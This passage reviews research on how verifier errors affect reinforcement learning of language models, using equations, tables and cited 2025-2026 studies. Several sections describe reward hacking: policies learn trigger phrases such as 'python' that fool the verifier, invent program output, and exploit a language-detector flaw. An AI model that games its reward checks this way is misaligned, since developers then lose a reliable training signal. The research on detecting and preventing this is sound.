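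Laddha and colleagues also found that written reasoning helped on some subjects and hurt on others. Of the 13 judges they tested both ways, eight were more accurate on mathematics when they gave a quick verdict, and eight were more accurate on general reasoning when they wrote out their reasoning first. On a test of what pronouns refer to, written reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

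A recent judge may also be more lenient towards models from its own family. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on steps in software proofs with labels the researchers had agreed on. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-acceptance rate was 9.6 points higher for proofs by models from its own family than for other proofs, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 7.7 points higher. GPT-5 mini showed no such leniency. Leniency of this kind matters for training because the policy and the verifier may come from the same family, as they did in the run that collapsed.

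Two studies trained policies with verifiers of different sizes, and size did not reliably predict the result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write programs, using a language model to predict which tests each program would pass. The policy's best score, measured by running the tests, was 0.871 with a 30B verifier and 0.704 with a 4B one, compared with 0.900 when the test results supplied the reward. The study did only one run with each verifier and did not establish which difference between the verifiers caused the gap.

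The other study, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), used rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions. It measured how well each verifier agreed with three frontier models, then trained policies with each verifier. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B agreed with the frontier models far better than LFM2 24B did (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.76 and 0.54) and produced a much better policy, although the two verifiers are almost the same size. But better agreement did not always produce a better policy. On the wider set of medical questions, GPT-oss 20B agreed with the frontier models better than Grok 4.20 did, yet the policy trained with GPT-oss 20B scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok 4.20. The researchers did not examine which kinds of verifier error caused these results, so the study cannot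 show whether fewer false acceptances led to the better policies.

The high rates for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B should not be taken as typical of the best current judges. Even in 2025, o1 accepted far fewer empty answers than they did, and the strongest judges of computer-use tasks in 2026 were nearly balanced between false acceptance and false rejection. The 83% figure calls for the same caution because it describes only how Qwen2.5-72B judged one model. The finding that false acceptance rises with the answerer's strength has held up better, since it also appeared in the later Qwen3 models. The old rates still apply to verifiers built on Qwen2.5 or Llama-3, which are open models that developers can keep running unchanged.

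## How random errors change what the policy learns

The chance of a random error depends only on whether an answer is right, not on its wording, format or method. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, every wrong answer has a one-in-five chance of a reward, however it is written. The policy has nothing to exploit, so the main effect is a weaker training signal. Real verifier errors are seldom random, but the random case has a simple theory, and several studies have tested it by adding random errors to accurate rewards.

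### Why J multiplies the signal

Let F again be the false-acceptance rate, and let θ be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are right. A wrong answer receives an average reward of F, and a right answer receives F + J, where J is the difference between the two.

GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which is F + Jθ on average. This leaves:

right answer: (F + J) − (F + Jθ) = J(1 − θ)

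wrong answer: F − (F + Jθ) = −Jθ

F cancels out. Without errors the two values would be 1 − θ and −θ, so random errors multiply both by J. For example, if a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones (J = 0.75), and the policy is right 30% of the time, right answers are 0.525 above the mean instead of 0.7, and wrong ones are 0.225 below it instead of 0.3.

A verifier that rewards many wrong answers can still train a policy. If it accepts all of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, a right answer is twice as likely as a wrong one to receive full reward. A single group can still push the policy the wrong way, but over thousands of groups the difference adds up in favor of right answers.

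### Learning, drift and decline

Rad and colleagues built these averages into a model of training on a single question. They sort the policy's responses into a few recurring ways of answering, some right and some wrong, and follow how training moves probability between them. The process resembles natural selection, because ways of answering that earn more than the average become more common. With one right way and one wrong way, θ changes at the rate

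dθ/dt = η × (J/σ) × θ²(1 − θ)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive while θ is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above 0, right answers become more common until they take over.
- If J is 0, nothing pulls the policy either way, and it drifts with the luck of which answers it samples.
- If J is below 0, wrong answers take over.

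In the model, if θ is exactly 0, it stays at 0 however accurate the verifier is, because training cannot reinforce a right answer that the policy never writes.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but do not change where the policy ends up. They estimate that training with J at 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. That figure is only a rough guide because many training runs use Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Plesner and colleagues point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a smaller average gradient therefore need not mean proportionally smaller steps. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, Adam would largely undo the change, but it cannot undo the lower ratio of signal to noise.

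To test the three cases, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program, then flipped the result at random, independently for each program. The policy wrote eight programs for each of 10,239 problems and went through the set twice, which took 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the trained policy solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The starting model solved about 12.8%.

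| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the sizes match less well at the bottom. A J of −0.1 should produce a slow decline, but the policy lost nearly all of its ability in the time that the policy with a J of 0.3 took to gain two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer responses. The training software scores a response as zero if it exceeds the length limit, which adds false rejections and lowers J further.

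The experiment does not show whether errors change what the policy eventually learns. All the runs stopped after two passes, when even the policy trained without verifier errors solved only a fifth of the problems, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do.

### Why equal J need not mean equal harm

The two rows with J at 0.3 have different results, although the average signal after subtracting the group mean is the same. One reason is that GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ instead of J.

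σ depends on how many answers the verifier accepts. If that share is p = F + Jθ, then σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the verifier accepts half of the answers and small when it accepts almost none or almost all. Suppose that 5% of answers are right and J is 0.6. A verifier that makes only false rejections accepts 60% of the right answers and nothing else, or 3% of all answers, so σ is 0.17 and the gap is 3.5. A verifier that makes only false acceptances accepts every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones, or 43% in total. Its σ is 0.50, and the gap is 1.2.

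| Answers that are right | Errors | Answers accepted | Gap (J/σ) | Uniform groups of eight | Average gap in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% | 4.6 | 66% | 2.5 |
| 5% | False rejections only | 3% | 3.5 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 5% | False acceptances only | 43% | 1.2 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 95% | None | 95% | 4.6 | 66% | 2.5 |
| 95% | False rejections only | 57% | 1.2 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 95% | False acceptances only | 97% | 3.5 | 78% | 1.5 |

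J/σ exaggerates the difference because it assumes very large groups. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times per group, and 5% of its answers are right. If the verifier makes only false rejections, 78% of groups contain no accepted answer, and the policy learns nothing from them. If it makes only false acceptances, that share falls to about 1%. The last column counts uniform groups as zero, which brings the two gaps much closer together (1.5 and 1.1). The verifier with false rejections still has a modest advantage on hard questions.

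The two verifiers also differ in what they reinforce. On the hard questions, the first accepts only correct answers, so training gets few but good updates. The second produces an update from nearly every group, but only about 12% of the answers it accepts are correct, so its signal emerges only after averaging over many updates.

When 95% of answers are right, false rejections now do more damage than false acceptances, because 43% of answers get no reward and nearly all of those are right. When half of the answers are right, the two verifiers have the same gap (1.3, compared with 2.0 for an accurate verifier). So which error is worse at equal J changes as the policy improves, at least under GRPO.

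Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that the average gap under this variant is J for both verifiers. But when 5% of answers are right, rewards from the verifier with false acceptances vary about three times as much around the same average signal as those from the other verifier, so the updates are noisier.

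This calculation fits the two runs at J = 0.3. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is about 1.6 with false rejections only and 0.7 with false acceptances only. In groups of eight, the averages are 0.75 and 0.60. Both comparisons favour false rejections, and the policy trained with only false rejections finished 1.4 points ahead, or about eight of the 594 problems. However, 12.8% is an average, and the comparison would have favoured false acceptances on problems that the policy already solved most of the time.

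Rad and colleagues offer a different explanation, which seems to point in the wrong direction. In their model, once a policy is nearly always right, the share of wrong answers falls inversely with the square of the number of training steps if there are no false rejections, but only inversely with the number of steps if there are some. Cutting wrong answers from 4% to 1% would then require training for twice as long in the first case and four times as long in the second. The model therefore favours the verifier with only false acceptances, but that verifier did worse. The model also describes the end of training, when these policies were still failing about 85% of the problems. Their practical warning that false acceptances are especially dangerous is therefore reasonable for hard problems, but their experiment does not support it for easy ones.

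### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate random errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), who used a different kind of flip. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and, for a random share of them, reversed the reward of every answer, so that wrong answers scored 1 and right answers 0. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, with four answers to each question.

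Without flips, the policy's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), it still reached 72.02%. With 50% flipped (J = 0), training collapsed.

The loss of under four points understates the effect of the errors, because most of the rise in accuracy from 5% required no information about correctness. In the same study, Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the policy began to reason at such length that it ran out of space for an answer. Accurate rewards beat that peak by 5.6 points, and the run with 40% flips beat it by 1.8, or about a third as much. That fraction is closer to what a J of 0.2 would suggest than the loss of under four points is.

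Lv and colleagues similarly conclude that Qwen2.5-7B had already learned to reason before this training, which mostly taught it to use what it knew. Even a wrong answer may contain sound reasoning worth reinforcing.

They chose to flip whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to do little more than slow training. Plesner and colleagues compared the two and found the opposite. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a group of 16 answers to each problem. The reward for each answer was the share of three unit tests that the program passed. The next table shows the results of reversing every test result in a randomly chosen share of groups, with a new random choice each time a problem came up. Scores are the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, taken from two fixed points late in training.

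| Groups flipped | J | Score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 |

At error rates up to 20%, the loss was under one point, but with three to six runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than the loss. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

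Even at a rate of 10%, flipping individual answers or test results lowers the score more than flipping whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results for 10% of programs, chosen separately within each group, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. It fell to 0.854 when they reversed 10% of individual test results, but only to 0.891 when they flipped 10% of whole groups. Another model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern, losing 3.0 to 3.9 points from the finer-grained flips and 0.5 from whole-group flips. Most of the fine-grained results rest on one or two runs, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

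A possible reason is that reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which only reverses the sign of every advantage. If the four answers to a question should have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, they get −1, −1, +1 and +1. With 10% of groups reversed, the average advantage of a right answer is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8, so the signal is on average exactly J times the correct one. The standard deviation does not change, so it adds no further loss.

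Flipping the rewards of individual answers changes how answers compare within their group. For example, with groups of 16, right-or-wrong rewards, and a question where 5% or 95% of answers are right, flipping 10% of individual rewards shrinks the average gap between right and wrong answers to about 64% of its error-free size, compared with 80% when all the rewards in 10% of groups are flipped.

Random errors on individual answers also create updates where there should be none. If all 16 answers in a group are right and each verdict has a 10% chance of being flipped, 81% of such groups contain at least one false rejection. Reversing every verdict in a group does not cause this problem, because verdicts that were all the same stay the same. The unwanted updates cancel on average, but they add noise, and groups with only right answers become more common as the policy improves. Plesner and colleagues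 note that the algebra alone does not prove which kind of error leads to a better policy.

The researchers did not flip the −0.25 penalty for responses with no code block. Even with 50% flips, the policy could therefore learn to format its answer and finish within the length limit, and its best score averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Some of the improvement at lower flip rates may also come from formatting rather than better programs.

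Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations, but their design cannot show which error does more harm. For each group, one random draw decided whether to reject all the right answers and another whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one happens, every answer gets the same reward and the group drops out. If both happen, the group's rewards are reversed. Swapping the two rates leaves the chances of each outcome unchanged, so the two errors are interchangeable in this design. Rad and colleagues' pair of runs at J = 0.3 is better evidence because it flipped answers independently.

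### Why some studies find larger losses

*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports much larger losses from random errors in several models. The researchers flipped the reward of each answer independently and trained with Dr. GRPO, so in theory J alone should scale the average signal. The table gives accuracy after training, measured with correct rewards. At J = 0.7 the verifier accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, and at J = 0.3 the rates were 30% and 40%.

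| Policy | Test | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Grade-school mathematics | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Grade-school mathematics | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Competition mathematics | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Competition mathematics | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Competition mathematics | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

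Across all settings, losses ranged from 0.2 points (Llama-3.2-3B at J = 0.3) to 30.7 points (Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1). Gupta and Joshi attribute the gap between these results and the milder ones mainly to differences in training.

The studies differ in training budget. If errors only slow learning, a policy trained with a verifier whose J is 0.5 will have learned roughly as much as one trained without errors had at the halfway point, and a study that stops both at the same step will record a loss. The runs in *Noise-corrected GRPO* had a fixed number of passes through the data. So did those of Rad and colleagues, whose clean run was still far from solving most problems. Lv and colleagues' scores had levelled off by step 150, so slower learning had less effect on their comparison.

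Another is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which many developers add to keep training stable. It is usually called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. Random errors weaken the first but not the second, so the policy settles closer to where it started, however long training lasts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves this for an idealised version of GRPO, in which each update takes the odds of a right answer to

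odds = starting odds × exp(J / (βσ))

where β is the weight of the penalty and σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own model. "Rate, not fate" therefore holds only without the penalty, and their experiment had none. Neither did those of Lv and colleagues or Plesner and colleagues.

The size of this effect depends heavily on β. For a policy that starts at 20% accuracy, with β at 1, the formula predicts a final accuracy of about 68% with an error-free verifier and about 45% with one that makes each type of error 20% of the time. With β at 0.1, both end above 99.9%. In theory, then, verifier errors should reduce accuracy little when the penalty is light, although the formula assumes that the policy can shift its probabilities freely on each question, which a real model cannot. The experiments give some evidence that the penalty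 or the budget limited these policies. Correcting for the known error rates, which in Dr. GRPO just multiplies every advantage by 1/J, raised accuracy in every row of the table, though usually not to the error-free level.

The runs also lacked clipping, a standard limit on how far one batch of answers can change the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about six points. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from unstable updates that clipping would have prevented.

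None of this explains why models trained in the same way differ so much. At J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points, more than half of its accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B also did slightly better with more errors than with fewer, so differences of a point or two in the table probably mean little. But a 27-point loss is far too large to dismiss.

Lv and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model reasons before training. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker than the Qwen models in their study even with accurate rewards, and it tolerated flips poorly. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. But this explanation fits other experiments poorly. In the table, a Llama model has the smallest loss, and the largest Qwen model has the largest loss at J = 0.3. Plesner and colleagues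 also trained Llama 3.1 8B, on programs with whole-group flips, and its best scores were between 0.643 and 0.678, compared with 0.658 without flips. Its scores later fell well below those peaks, with or without flips. The studies differ in model, task, algorithm and kind of flip, so they cannot show why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in one but not in another.

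## Errors the policy can learn to trigger or avoid

Many real verifier errors depend on the answer itself, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them, which it can't do with random errors. A string matcher rejects "0.5" every time the reference is "1/2", and the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run kept accepting the same empty opening phrase. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with random flips "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

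A verifier's error is systematic if its probability depends on some feature of the question or answer other than whether the answer is correct. The feature might be a format, a keyword or the size of a numerical mistake. When errors are systematic, the verifier's error rates can change during training even if the verifier stays the same.

Training a policy against a verifier can lower the verifier's larger error rate and raise its smaller one. Suppose a verifier rejects every right answer written as a decimal and accepts every wrong answer that opens with "Certainly". At the start, half of the right answers are decimals and a tenth of the wrong answers open with "Certainly", so the false-rejection rate is 50% and the false-acceptance rate is 10%. Right answers earn a reward only when written as fractions, so the policy shifts toward fractions and the false-rejection rate falls toward zero.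 Wrong answers earn a reward only when they open with "Certainly", so the policy shifts toward that opening and the false-acceptance rate rises toward 100%.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this asymmetry on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so they could plant one error at a time in a correct verifier and still measure the oracle reward. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, mostly with DAPO. At each step, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. The table gives accuracy on 500 further problems after training.

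| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that set formulas on their own line | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that do not | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
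| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of a run with an accurate verifier but ends up at a similar level. For example, when the verifier rejected right answers that used a common formula layout, the policy first dropped the layout and then learned to add. Some rows marked "delay" may not be true delays. OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points below the accurate-verifier run after random false rejections, and 9 points below it when the verifier required the layout. A longer run might have closed those gaps, but this was not tested.

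In a plateau, the oracle reward rises but levels off too low. When the verifier had a tolerance for near misses, its false-acceptance rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the rewards within nearly every group were the same and the policy had little left to learn from. Making the tolerance ten times wider must have led the verifier to accept far more wrong answers at the start, but it lowered the oracle reward by only another 2 to 4 points.

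The policy could still add despite the plateau. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen policy trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% for the policy trained without errors, but it was less reliable than it should have been. It may also have learned rather little, since the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% when sampled with less randomness.

In a collapse, the oracle reward falls, sometimes to almost zero. The policy trained with the "python" error began to write Python code, which it could not run, and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637. The policy trained with the "Certainly" error did not change its method in this way and wrote the word at the start of an ordinary worked solution.

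A policy can start using a word that triggers false acceptances when it trains on groups with no right answer, because a single false acceptance has its largest effect there. If a policy is right 20% of the time on every problem, about 41% of groups of four have no right answer. Once every answer contains the word, all the rewards are equal, so training does not correct the habit.

These outcomes recurred across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

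A trigger also has to work reliably for a policy to learn to exploit it. When "python" earned a false acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen policy began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. The difference in expected reward can explain at most part of this result. A right answer is always rewarded, so a policy that is right more than half the time earns more by solving the problem. But only about a fifth of answers were right at the start, when using the word would have earned more.

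Some systematic errors are hard for the policy to trigger. Egashira and colleagues also planted an error that accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain interval. The false-acceptance rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the error only delayed training. Wide intervals did more harm, as did an interval around 300 tokens, the length that answers reach even under an accurate verifier.

### Predicting which triggers do harm

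To predict whether a trigger leads to a plateau or a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

S_t is the set of sampled answers that contain trigger t, |S_t| is the number of answers in it, and A*(y) is the oracle advantage of answer y, which is the advantage it would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is therefore the mean oracle advantage of the answers in S_t. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than other answers to the same question.

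Take a group of four answers, two right and two wrong.

| Answer | Oracle advantage | Contains "Certainly" | Contains "python" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | +1 | Yes | No |
| 2 (right) | +1 | Yes | No |
| 3 (wrong) | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 (wrong) | −1 | No | Yes |

The conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or +0.33, for "Certainly" and (−1 − 1) / 2, or −1, for "python". A phrase that appeared in all four answers would score zero, because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

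The researchers then ran a larger test with three-word phrases as triggers. They sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo3-7B and looked for phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. Of the suitable phrases, 30 had a positive conditional advantage and 119 had a negative one. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 positive phrases and for each of a random quarter of the negative ones.

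| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Right answers tend to contain these phrases, so even a rare one becomes more common as the policy improves, and so do the false acceptances it triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Rare ones usually faded out because right answers, which were becoming more common, seldom contained them. The policy trained with "let me verify" ended up solving the sums without using the phrase.

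Starting frequency is the obvious explanation for the difference between "Let me verify" and "reason step by", which have almost the same conditional advantage, but the prompt may also matter. It contains "reason step by", and the policy that learned to use that phrase copied the prompt repeatedly without answering. That habit might have been ruinous at a lower frequency too. With only one run per phrase, some of the scatter is also due to chance.

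Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The four examples do not fit that rule, under which "let me verify" should have been more harmful than "to the result" but was less harmful. Instead, the sign of the conditional advantage seems to determine what effect a trigger would have, and the starting frequency seems to determine whether a harmful trigger becomes common.

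A trigger has no effect if the policy never writes it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never produced "python" during training, and its run looked like one with an accurate verifier. The same planted error ruined the other two models, so no one could have predicted the result by auditing the verifier alone.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a related pattern with a model-based judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, adding a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

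An odds ratio measured how strongly the feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps, where 1 means no association. When the feature was a set of favoured words, the ratio was 1.09 on instruction following, and exploitation began at step 116. On health questions, the ratio was 0.57, and exploitation began at step 460. The other four runs fit the same pattern within each dataset, with exploitation starting earlier when the ratio was higher, although six runs is a small sample.

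Features associated with poor responses therefore spread slowly in these runs, but they did spread. Egashira and colleagues trained on each phrase for at most 300 steps, so some of the rare phrases that seemed harmless might have caught on later. An important difference, however, is that Wang and colleagues added their bonus to the ordinary score, so even a good response gained from including the feature. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, a correct answer to a sum already earned the full reward of 1, so adding a trigger phrase gained it nothing.

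### Why a narrower tolerance did worse

A verifier that accepts near misses only above or only below the true value makes fewer errors than one that accepts them on both sides. When Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance in this way, the false-acceptance rate started lower but still rose to nearly 100%, and the final accuracy was worse than with the full tolerance, especially for OLMo3-7B.

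A one-sided tolerance may teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true total is 100 and the policy's totals scatter by up to 5 on either side of a central value. If the verifier accepts 90 to 110, totals centered on 100 always earn the reward. If it accepts only 100 to 110, totals centered on 100 fail about half the time, while totals centered on 105 never fail. The narrower range therefore rewards the policy for overestimating, although the wider one doesn't distinguish good answers from slightly better ones.

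Even a two-sided tolerance is not always safe. In the instruction-tuned model, every tolerance led to collapse except the smallest, 0.01%, which led to a plateau. That model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

### False rejections the policy can and cannot escape

The most extreme case of false rejection in the study was a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Its false-rejection rate began close to 100% because both models normally answered in English. J was therefore close to zero, and a theory that treated the errors as random would predict almost no learning, but training was only delayed. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B learned to exploit a fault in the program that identified the language, which let its English answers pass if they were filled with repeated words.

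Both policies recovered their accuracy by learning an unwanted behavior. The oracle reward checks only the number, so it does not reflect this drawback, but a developer whose users read English would notice it.

A habit that avoids one verifier error can also change how another error affects training. One verifier rejected answers in English but accepted any answer containing "Certainly", so the result depended on which rule took priority when an English answer contained the word. When rejection took priority, Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo3-7B collapsed completely under the same rules.

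The policy cannot avoid false rejections if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject. For example, a verifier might reject all answers to geometry questions because it cannot read the notation in the answer key. Rewording the answers would not help, so these questions would contribute nothing to training, and the policy could improve at geometry only through what it learns elsewhere. Egashira and colleagues argue this point but did not test it experimentally. The error is systematic, but it depends on the question, which the policy does not choose.

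### Adding a trusted check

A developer may have a trusted check that is too expensive to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating it with the faulty verifier. When they used the trusted check on one step in ten, errors that had caused a plateau mostly just delayed learning. The collapse caused by "python" still happened, only a little more slowly, and preventing it took the trusted check on every second step.

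In most cases the policy kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work, and the faulty verifier's false-acceptance rate still rose to 100%. Because the faulty verifier then accepted everything, its steps produced no update and the policy learned only from the trusted steps, which is why the curve looks like a slower version of normal training. By the end, a developer who removed the trusted check would have no training signal left.

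Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some outside information of this kind is necessary. The record of a training run contains questions, answers and verdicts, and it would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Therefore, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to find the false acceptances, or to reduce them without also reducing right answers. The proof assumes no other knowledge of what is correct. A person who notices invented Python output supplies such knowledge.

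They also tested a remedy on a verifier with a planted error. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The remedy was to audit some accepted answers for correctness and adjust each update to make the audited errors less likely. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. This seems to require much less checking than a trusted check on every second step, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

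### Wrong reference answers

A wrong answer key causes errors that depend on the question. If the key lists 7 but the true answer is 9, the verifier rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts 7. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied the case in which the wrong answers in the key are mistakes the model itself had made.

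An earlier study had reported that training on wrong reference answers did surprisingly little harm. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of its supposedly wrong references and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some references were right answers in an unfamiliar form. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO. The policy trained with every reference wrong scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of competition problems than one trained on correct references. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, with no threshold between harmless and harmful shares.

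During training, the average reward was 149% higher with the wrong reference answers than with correct ones, because the policy already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the policy for its existing mistakes and it stops exploring alternatives. When given several attempts at each problem, the trained policy solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

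References chosen at random did far more damage, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This is possibly because a model's own mistakes usually follow from partly sound reasoning, which is still worth reinforcing, whereas a match with a random number happens by chance.

Changing the algorithm did not help when half of the references were wrong. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO, including one that corrects for known error rates, and they gave it the true rates. All five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct references. The correction for error rates assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected, but here the chance of rejection was 100% on some questions and almost zero on others.

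Human mistakes had a similar effect. In a sample of 600 database questions from a widely used training set, Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than on the corrected one.

Gupta and Joshi class these as errors that the policy cannot exploit. This needs some qualification, because the policy did collect rewards for wrong answers, but it had no trick that worked on every question. Unlike writing "python", which earns a reward on any question, answering 7 earns one only where the key says 7.

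Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this difference in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a very small model that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so the false-acceptance rate was always the same. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% if each problem had its own wrong answer. If all 64 shared one, it averaged 16% across ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56%, and it rose much further when the model learned in larger steps.

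The number of problems that share a wrong answer matters because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer slightly more likely on the others. Training on those other problems then makes it less likely if the verifier rejects it, or more likely still if the verifier accepts it. In an experiment that gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. The wrong reference answers in a real dataset are mostly scattered rather than shared across problems, which may be why they lower accuracy gradually without causing a sudden collapse.

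### What planted errors leave open

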